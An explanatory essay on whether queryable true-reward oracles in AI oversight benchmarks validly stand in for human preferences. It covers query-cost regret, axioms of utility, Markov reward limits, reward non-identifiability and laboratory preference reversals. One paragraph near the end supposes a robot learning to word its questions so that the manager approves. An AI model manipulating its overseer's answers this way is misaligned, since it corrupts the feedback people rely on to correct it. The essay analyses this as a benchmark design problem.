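# Whether a queryable true-reward oracle is a valid stand-in for human values

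## What oracle benchmarks test and what they assume about people

An oracle benchmark tests AI systems that must sometimes ask a person what to do. The designers write a reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. They hide this function from the agent, the program under test. The agent chooses its own actions and can learn about the reward only by making queries. Each query goes to a true-reward oracle, a component that always returns the correct reward or a choice computed from it. The agent's score is the total true reward of all its actions, including those it took without asking, minus a query cost for each query.

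In an oracle benchmark, the oracle stands in for a person. Nobody can check every step of a system that acts all day, so AI safety researchers want agents that need minimal oversight, asking a person only as often as safe behaviour requires. The benchmark measures that ability. But unlike the oracle, real people answer inconsistently, respond to wording, change their minds and may have no fixed reward to report. How well the score predicts an agent's performance with real people depends on how much these differences matter.

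### A worked example

Suppose a cleaning robot finds a stack of old printouts on a desk. The office manager wants such stacks either cleared or kept, and the robot puts the probability of "cleared" at 0.7. Clearing the stack is worth +10 if the manager wants it cleared and -20 if the manager wants it kept. Leaving it is worth 0.

If the robot clears the stack without asking, it earns 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If it asks first, with a penalty of 1 for the query, it clears the stack only after a yes and earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 - 1 = 6 on average. Asking is better because it avoids the -20, and it would still be better with any penalty below 6.

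Now suppose there are ten desks with identical stacks, and one wish of the manager's covers them all.

| Strategy | Total if the manager wants them gone | Total if the manager wants them kept | Average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, always clear | 100 | -200 | 10 | 60 |
| Ask at every desk | 90 | -10 | 60 | 10 |
| Ask once, reuse the answer | 99 | -1 | 69 | 1 |

Regret is how much worse an agent does than a stated standard. The standard here is a robot that knew the manager's wish from the start, which would average 70. Neither the robot that asks at every desk nor the robot that asks once ever throws away a paper it should have kept. The robot that asks at every desk asks nine more questions, so a benchmark that penalizes queries ranks it below the robot that asks once.

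### Where the design came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem that these benchmarks measure. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot would have to rely on easily checked signals, such as visible dirt, and "limited calls to the true objective function". It should throw out stray candy wrappers, put stray cellphones aside, and only occasionally ask whether anyone has lost something.

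Their formal version starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They proposed that the agent see its reward on only a small fraction of steps, while the evaluators score it on all of them. The variant that interested them most lets the agent choose when to request the reward. For early experiments they suggested Atari games, where an agent might learn to play from a handful of requests, for example by asking how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up. Here a game's score replaces a user's considered judgement, which is reasonable for a first experiment, and they listed tasks with rewards from real people as a later step. But their description of the problem had already treated asking a human as one way to evaluate the correct objective, with expense as the only drawback.

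The price of a question entered the mathematics with Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2016. Their simplest case is a bandit problem. In each of *n* rounds the agent picks one of several options, or "arms", and each arm pays a random reward around an average that the agent does not know. In an ordinary bandit problem the agent sees every reward. In theirs it sees a reward only if it pays a fixed cost *c*, and it tries to minimise

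$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward received in round $t$, $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent queried in that round and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance. The regret column in the office example uses the same formula with *c* = 1, but the timing differs slightly. Krueger and colleagues' agent can see the reward only for the action it has just taken, so the robot would have to act on the first stack before learning the reward, and asking once would average 63 instead of 69.

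Learning is harder when an agent must give up some reward, *c*, each time it queries the reward of an action. Its worst-case regret grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, against $n^{1/2}$ for an ordinary bandit problem, because it loses *c* on every query when comparing two nearly equal arms, while an ordinary learner loses only the small gap between them. The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) explains why standard exploration methods fail in this setting. An optimistic agent, for example, acts as though its most hopeful guess about the rewards were known fact. An agent that knows the rewards has no reason to query them, so the optimistic agent never queries and never learns. An agent also can't protect its score by not querying, since unseen rewards still count towards the total.

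The hidden score comes from a separate source, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small chessboard-like worlds with two scoring rules each. The agent trains on a visible reward function, and the designers grade it on a performance function that it never sees. In one world, a box blocks the way to a goal. The visible reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly. The performance function also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where it can no longer be moved. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), written for general readers, says this second score measures "what we actually want the agent to do".

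Leike and colleagues treated the performance function as the ground truth within their test. They acknowledged that in real cases it would be only implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that neither the designer nor the agent could access it. Their agents had no way to query it, and the researchers left out the problem of limited oversight because they found it too hard to build as a gridworld. The modern oracle benchmark combines their hidden performance function with the penalized queries of Krueger and colleagues.

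Recent versions test language-model agents and often penalize requests for help instead of reward queries. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At chosen points, a controller lets the agent continue, hands the task to a helper, or quits. Success scores 1, failure -1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 deducted for a handoff and 0.01 for every step. In the main tests, the helper is ALFWorld's built-in expert planner, which works out a solution from the agent's current state. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the helper plays the next three moves of a stored "gold" solution and then returns control. On ALFWorld, a controller that called for help whenever failure looked likely had a regret of 0.506. The regret was 0.110 for a controller that had learned from the results of past handoffs, largely because it could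 distinguish failing episodes that an expert could rescue from those it could not.

An oracle can also help by supplying missing facts. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes 300 programming and database tasks, removes or obscures three to five necessary details in each, and stores the correct values in a registry. The agent can ask questions through a tool named ask_human, which returns a stored detail if the question targets it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The scoring formula penalizes irrelevant questions by combining the share of questions that hit a gap with the share of gaps the agent asks about. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions scores 14.5%.

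In April 2026, the models in that study solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had every detail, and 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. Models have improved quickly since. On the late-2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in April, scores 38.33. Understanding what a high score is evidence of matters more as agents approach the top of such leaderboards.

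### Why designers use an oracle, and what it leaves open

The most obvious reason for using an oracle is that human feedback is expensive. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay on training AI systems with human judgements, describes the expense of human interaction as already a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI. Leike and colleagues trained each of their agents for a million steps and repeated the training with 20 random seeds. A panel of volunteers could not keep up with an agent that might ask for feedback at any of those steps.

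An oracle's replies also stay the same over time. Trinh and colleagues put a frozen language model behind ask_human and had it only match questions to stored details, so that other laboratories could repeat the test without the noise of a simulated user who improvises. An oracle also provides a known right answer. The regret formula contains $\mu^*$, the mean reward of the best option, and a designer can be sure of that number only if they wrote the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says games are popular in this research for a similar reason, because progress in them is easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately chose a near-perfect expert so that a weak helper would not obscure the comparison between controllers.

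All of this makes the benchmark reliable, meaning that it gives the same result under the same conditions. A good test must also measure what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly while missing part of its target. The question of construct validity arises for any quality that has no direct measure, a point *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, writing in 1955. The paper contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers and scales. A ruler measures length directly, but no instrument directly measures safe behaviour under minimal oversight.

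A benchmark can measure the wrong thing without anyone noticing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that one test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did, so it may well measure reasoning. Oracle benchmarks may have a similar problem. An agent might rank highly because it is good at estimating a fixed number from clean readings, which is a different skill from finding out what somebody wants.

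The psychometrician Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, which *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies to a safety benchmark. By this standard, a test is valid for a quality only if the quality exists and changes in it cause changes in the scores. Whether the quality exists is an open question for oracle benchmarks, since they define it by what a person values. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety scores as proxies of proxies, in that researchers turn an abstract idea into scenarios, then turn behaviour in the scenarios into numbers. An oracle adds two more proxies, because it stands for a person's answers, which in turn stand for what the person values.

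### Four assumptions about people

Those two links hold under four assumptions. Each has a definite place in the office example, and each can fail while the others hold.

The existence assumption is that what a person values can be written as one fixed reward function. In the example, this means the +10 and the -20 are facts about the manager before anyone asks. It also means they share a unit with the penalty for interrupting, so that losing a stack of papers is exactly twenty times as bad as an interruption. The robot's decision depends on that ratio. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proved that an agent with accurate confidence should act alone only when its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a mistake. For the robot that is 1 - 1/20, or 95%, and its confidence of 70% is well below that, so it should ask.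 If the manager dislikes both interruptions and losing papers but has no fixed ratio between them, the robot has no threshold to apply.

Designers can make the existence assumption hold by choosing suitable tasks. Trinh and colleagues rejected any missing detail that lacked a single unambiguous resolution. In one of their examples, a database request refers to "countries in the Middle East". They note that the right list can depend on the user, but the registry holds only one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by contrast, assumes that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task.

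The accuracy assumption is that the person's answers report that reward function, apart from random error. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) explicitly includes this assumption in its problem statement: "The user knows the rewards and unsafe states", and the difficulty is the burden of asking. In the office example, a yes guarantees against the -20 only if the answer is accurate.

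The exception for random error matters less than it appears to, because repeated questions can correct much of that error. Suppose the manager gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random. Asking once then averages 56 over the ten desks instead of 69. If the robot asks three times before it starts and follows the majority, it averages about 63, which recovers more than half of the loss. Suppose instead that the robot's wording draws a yes whatever the manager wants. Asking once then averages 9 and asking three times averages 7, while never asking averages 10. Extra questions lower the average without correcting the error. The accuracy assumption does not allow for this kind of error.

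Under the stability assumption, the reward function does not change with time, with being asked, or with what the agent does. Krueger and colleagues built this in by drawing each arm's rewards from a distribution that stays the same in every round. Asking once has an advantage only because of this assumption, which lets the robot use the first desk's answer at nine others. In the extreme case, where the manager's wish is drawn afresh at each desk with the same 70:30 odds, asking at every desk still averages 60, but asking once and reusing the answer falls from 69 to 12.3. The robot's own work could also change what the manager wants, if seeing five bare desks gave the manager a taste for them. A benchmark that fixes the reward before the agent starts cannot represent that change.

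Finally, the authority assumption is that the agent should be judged by the answer given now. The manager might sincerely say yes at the end of a long day and a week later think it was a bad decision, or the papers might have belonged to colleagues whom nobody consulted. The benchmark would still award +10 a stack, because its designers computed the score and the oracle's replies from the same function.

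DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests show how easy this assumption is to make. They used people's real choices as ground truth: whether a lender approved an application, which of two films a user rated higher, and whether crowd-workers labelled a comment toxic. This is an improvement on an invented reward, but an agent is still scored as correct when it reproduces a hasty or prejudiced loan decision and as mistaken when it departs from one.

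### Two uses of a benchmark

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude, because validity is a property of a claim. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) takes from earlier work on measurement the principle that broader claims need stronger evidence.

Researchers can use an oracle benchmark to compare algorithms. Krueger and colleagues tested several rules for deciding when to stop querying, at query costs of 2 and 50. Their own rule never quite beat the best of the others, but it was more robust across the two costs. This result concerns algorithms that receive correct answers at a fixed cost, so it requires no assumption about people, and an oracle is the right tool for it.

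The other use is to predict that a deployed agent will behave safely while querying a person as rarely as it queried the oracle in the test. This prediction depends on the four assumptions holding, or on evidence that an agent does little harm where they fail.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest how much the two uses differ. On 300 new tasks, they replaced the expert planner with a real, fallible helper, the language model GPT-5.4, and the controllers kept the same ranking. The controller that had learned from handoff results called for help in 35% of episodes and succeeded in 45%, while the one that reacted to likely failure called for help in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every episode succeeded only 40% of the time.

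Other results in the same study were more sensitive to the helper. When the planner stopped after two or three steps, most of the training signals that had beaten failure prediction lost their advantage. Only a controller that estimated the value of both continuing and handing over kept its advantage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the measured benefit of better-chosen interventions rose from 0.028 to 0.127 when gold answers replaced the agent's own second attempt. Comparisons between algorithms can therefore depend on how good the help is, and a perfect helper can overstate the practical value of asking skilfully. Replacing the helper with GPT-5.4 in the 300-task test was also a limited change. GPT-5.4 makes mistakes, but the environment still decided what counted as success, so the test involved no uncertainty about anyone's preferences.

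Failure on an oracle benchmark is stronger evidence of how an agent would behave with people than success is. Leike and colleagues offered their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in a very simple world is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one. They also warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists. If a robot throws out the papers without asking, when a truthful manager would have answered for one point, a less reliable manager will not correct that fault. But a robot that asks once and never again has shown only that it can serve a manager who has definite, unchanging wishes, reports them truthfully and should have the final say.

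## When preferences can be written as a reward function: mathematical results

Mathematicians have worked out exactly when one fixed reward function can capture what a person values, as the existence assumption requires. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences. Preferences fit a scale of numbers, like the office robot's +10 and -20, if and only if they satisfy all four.

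### The four axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. For example, clearing a stack of papers without knowing what the manager wants is a lottery. In the table, $A \succsim B$ means the person finds A at least as good as B, $A \sim B$ means the person finds them equally good, and $pA + (1-p)B$ is a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise.

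| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ | The person can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | Preferences never run in a circle |
| Independence | $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for $0 < p < 1$ | Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change which is better |
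| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle option |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ that assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale. The person's preferences therefore determine the ratios between differences in utility. For example, losing a stack of papers is twenty times as bad as an interruption if the manager is indifferent between a certain interruption and a one-in-twenty chance of losing the stack.

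*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for language models, in which a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they can be represented by assigning a reward to each prompt-response pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the theorem justifies designing reward functions, but adds that learning from human feedback puts several of the theorem's assumptions in doubt.

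Independence is easy to break without feeling foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version of a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, with a draw from 100 tickets. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. They then choose between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 tickets in the second. Cancelling the 66 tickets that the two options share, the first choice requires

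$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the opposite. No utility function can satisfy both.

Continuity fails if a manager will accept no risk of losing a contract, however tidy the office becomes. A mistake is then infinitely worse than an interruption, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold for acting alone rises to 100%, and the robot must ask unless it is certain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops lexicographic rewards for such cases, which are ordered lists of numbers where a later number matters only when the earlier ones tie. But very many acts carry some tiny chance of the forbidden outcome, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for absolute moral prohibitions. For example, people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

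### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose the manager prefers filing system A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which makes $u(A)$ larger than itself. A benchmark could not calculate regret against this manager's best option, because the manager prefers another option to each one. A person might naturally form such a cycle by comparing A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and C and A on looks.

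Real judgements are noisy, so in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) a reward only has to reproduce how often people choose each option. The usual model sets the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over another equal to the difference between their rewards. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where people choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each with probability 2/3. Each choice has odds of 2 to 1, so each reward difference would have to be log 2, and the three would sum to 3 log 2. But the three differences must sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, so no reward fits these choices exactly. The best-fitting reward is the same for all three responses and predicts a 50:50 split for every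 pair.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that such a cycle can appear even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three colleagues rank filing systems A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A true-reward oracle would exist for each colleague, but no such oracle could reproduce the group's majority preferences.

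More detailed descriptions of the options can make the problem worse. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable error of a reward model into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as identical and shrinks as the model distinguishes more of them. The other comes from cycles and tends to grow, because the model then has more comparisons to reconcile. On three real datasets, including ratings of jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

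Recent methods can represent cyclic preferences faithfully because they model comparisons between responses and do not reduce each response to a single reward number, which is what a true-reward oracle reports. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, any preference function splits uniquely into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Its model scores a pair of responses by the difference between their rewards plus a second term that can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response.

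### Preferences with gaps

Completeness fails when a person has no view about how two options compare, which differs from being indifferent between them. A manager who is indifferent between two offices would move for a small bonus, while one who cannot compare them might decline even with the bonus.

A set of utility functions can represent such preferences. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) uses a standard theorem of this kind. If the preferences satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms, there is a family of functions $U_\alpha$ such that

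$$A \succsim B \iff U_\alpha(A) \ge U_\alpha(B) \text{ for every } \alpha$$

The person prefers A only if all the functions agree, and where they disagree there is no preference to report.

For example, suppose the manager is sure that losing a stack is worse than five interruptions and better than fifty, but has no view in between. The robot's threshold for acting alone could then lie anywhere from 80% to 98%. At its original confidence of 70%, the robot should ask under every function in the set, so the gap in the manager's preferences does no harm. At 90%, it should act under some functions and ask under others. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case average result across the whole set. At 90% confidence, acting alone has an expected loss equivalent to between 0.5 and 5 interruptions, while asking always causes one, so a robot following this rule would ask.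 It will ask more often than a robot with a precise ratio of twenty, even if both are equally sure of the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rule arguably much too cautious.

Some writers think a sensible agent would fill the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with this, but now argues that the agent could do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it committed in advance to a more complete set. A commenter objected that the argument considers only one decision rule, under which the agent refuses any trade that leaves it worse off by even one of its utility functions.

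Even if Wentworth is right that there is a reason to close the gap in the manager's preferences, that reason does not determine which ratio to choose. The manager could settle on ten or forty without contradicting any earlier preference. An oracle that reports twenty supplies a number the manager does not yet have. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI systems need to represent such gaps, along with priorities that no amount of another good can outweigh.

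### Rewards for sequences of actions

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns a number to each whole outcome. An agent that acts over many steps needs a reward for each step, and those rewards must add up to the outcome's number. The reward hypothesis is the claim that such rewards can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting this hypothesis means ruling out goals that a person cannot compare with each other.

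Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences the hypothesis holds for. They treat an outcome as a history, the full sequence of what an agent observed and did. If preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can simply be the utility it adds:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

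Here $h$ is the history so far and $h \cdot t$ is the same history followed by step $t$. This reward always exists, but an agent may need a complete memory of the past to calculate it. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires

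$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $t \cdot A$ is step $t$ followed by A, and $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them but may never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward represents them, with $\gamma$ as the discount on later rewards. They also published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

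Reasonable preferences can break the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a task with two situations and two actions, in which the agent should take a different action in each situation. In an office version, each of two desks holds a copy of a report, and a manager wants exactly one copy kept. Let $k_2$ and $c_2$ be the rewards for keeping and clearing the copy on the second desk.

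- If the robot keeps the first copy, it should clear the second, so $c_2$ must be greater than $k_2$.
- If the robot clears the first copy, it should keep the second, so $k_2$ must be greater than $c_2$.

No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, whatever the rewards at the first desk. The manager is rational, but the value of the second action depends on the first action.

Such tasks are common in small worlds. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours, 200 at a time, mostly in worlds with four situations and three actions. In nearly all conditions, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The researchers also provided an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A benchmark designer could use it to check a task. However, they also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single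 reward that works in all of them. A reward that captures a person's wish in the test environment may therefore fail to capture the same wish in deployment.

Designers can express more with several rewards at once than with one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic behaviours, some set of multidimensional rewards can pick it out. Bowling and colleagues point out that this added expressiveness requires violating at least one of the axioms.

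### Separating wishes from mistakes

Even if the manager has a reward function, the robot still has to infer it from what the manager does, and people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function paired with a planner that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

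"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, given some planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Suppose a manager tells a robot to clear every stack. The manager may want the stacks cleared and say so, may want them kept and reliably say the opposite of what would achieve this, or may want nothing in particular and say it out of habit. All three accounts predict the same words, so further observation cannot distinguish them. If an agent has no other information, then whatever it does, its regret under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

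Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the behaviour with a short calculation, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a short program can also turn the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as one whose planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour, so absurd pairs are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite.

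These results assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short. The final step, that a realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. Its main support is the amount of detail a realistic account needs. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This is a more serious problem than the usual ambiguity in inferring rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a bonus the agent gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Adding a potential does not change which behaviour is best, whereas reversing the reward makes the worst behaviour best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that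 a popular method, which treats people as noisily rational, can find a reward to fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, but that this may not be the person's actual reward if they aren't noisily rational.

Asking questions does not avoid the problem, because answers are behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot provide. The accuracy assumption is one of these, and an oracle benchmark makes it true by construction.

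A more modest approach is to study people's errors in tasks where the researcher already knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is bad. This assumption is normative, but few people would dispute it. The result applies to tasks where nobody knows the reward only if people make similar errors in them.

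### Whether people would correct their mistakes

A defender of the existence assumption can say that violations of the axioms are errors, which people would correct on reflection. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to psychological evidence that people violate the axioms. They distinguish a person's goals from how the person acts in pursuing them, and their theorem assumes only that the person can express the goals rationally.

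The defence is most convincing for cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. They end up with A again and less money, and could repeat this indefinitely. Most people who noticed this would presumably want to change one of their preferences.

This argument is less convincing for completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that rationality does not require a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists instead require that a person could fill the gaps without contradiction, possibly in many ways. Reflection does not clearly settle independence either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side.

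The defence also changes the oracle to represent the manager's judgement after careful thought, yet the benchmark still deducts one point for the answer. A robot that interrupts a real manager for a one-point penalty will get the manager's immediate reply. Waiting for the manager to reflect would carry a larger penalty, and the robot would need some way to know when the reflection was complete.

### Adding history and wording to the state

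Another defence is that the designers described the situation too narrowly. In the example of the two copies, the robot only needs to remember whether the first copy survived. The reward depends on the state, which is the description of the situation. If the state includes that fact, clearing the second copy can have one reward if the first survived and another if it did not. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds on this idea with a theory in which a person may value the same plan differently after a traumatic past than after an elating one.

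In practice, it is difficult to know what to remember. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained networks with a memory to discover facts missing from the state, using ratings of whole episodes. In one task, treasure was worth nothing unless the agent had already collected a key, and the state did not show whether it had. Agents trained with the learned memory and rewards matched or exceeded agents with direct access to the true ones. But the researchers knew in advance that a memory of two numbers was enough, so they limited it to two, and they used ratings from an oracle because experiments with people are costly.

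With a larger state, the robot may also have to ask many more questions. In the original office example, one wish covers ten desks, so one answer is enough. If the right action at each desk may instead depend on what the robot did at the earlier ones, there is one possible past at the first desk, two at the second, four at the third and 512 at the tenth, which makes 1,023 contexts. If the answer also depends on which of three wordings the robot uses and whether it asks in the morning or afternoon, there are 6,138. The robot meets only ten of these contexts on its first round, but all are new. Unless it assumes they are related, it has to ask at every desk and averages 60 instead of 69. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

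Most contexts are probably related, and an agent that knew how they were related could ask far fewer questions. But that knowledge would be another assumption about people, and the larger state doesn't help check it. Suppose the manager gives ten yes-or-no answers. If the manager has a single fixed wish and reports it truthfully, only two of the 1,024 possible patterns can occur, all yes or all no. Any other pattern would show that this theory is wrong. If every answer has its own context, a reward function can fit all 1,024 patterns by giving 1 to whatever the manager said and 0 to the alternative. It would fit random answers too, and it predicts nothing about the eleventh question.

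The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same move in decision theory. The choices in Allais's paradox become consistent if winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 counts as a different outcome from winning nothing through ordinary bad luck. But if any difference between outcomes may count, every set of preferences counts as consistent, and the theory becomes "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality.

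Suppose the reward depends on how the robot words its question, so that clearing a stack is worth +10 after "Shall I tidy this?" and -20 after "Shall I throw this away?" A robot that maximizes this reward will learn to ask about tidying. The designers would probably call that manipulation and say that the wording should not affect what clearing the stack is worth. They would not object in this way to a reward that depends on whether the other copy of a report survived. The manager's answers may vary with both the wording and the other copy's survival, so the designers have to decide for themselves which belongs in the reward.

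## How people answer questions about what they prefer: laboratory experiments

A manager's answer may depend on how a robot words its question, and experiments can measure how much. Psychologists and economists have studied such effects in people for more than fifty years, usually by presenting the same options in two ways and comparing the answers. Most of the options were gambles, consumer goods or photographs, so how far each result extends to other kinds of choices is a separate question.

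### Choosing and pricing

A true-reward oracle ranks two options the same way whether the agent asks which is better or what each is worth. People often rank them differently depending on which question they are asked. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this with pairs of bets that had nearly the same average payout. One bet in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

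The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but then usually asked a higher price for the long shot. The table gives each combination's share of all responses.

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

This pattern is called preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 showed it for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

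The accuracy assumption allows for random error, so it matters whether random error alone could produce this table. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and that choices and prices each misreport the true preference at some fixed rate. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares in the top row and $c$ and $d$ those in the bottom row, this model implies

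$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25. The model comes closest at $p = 1/2, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, however careless the students are. But one was almost fourteen times as common as the other. Asking again in the same form would not correct this kind of error.

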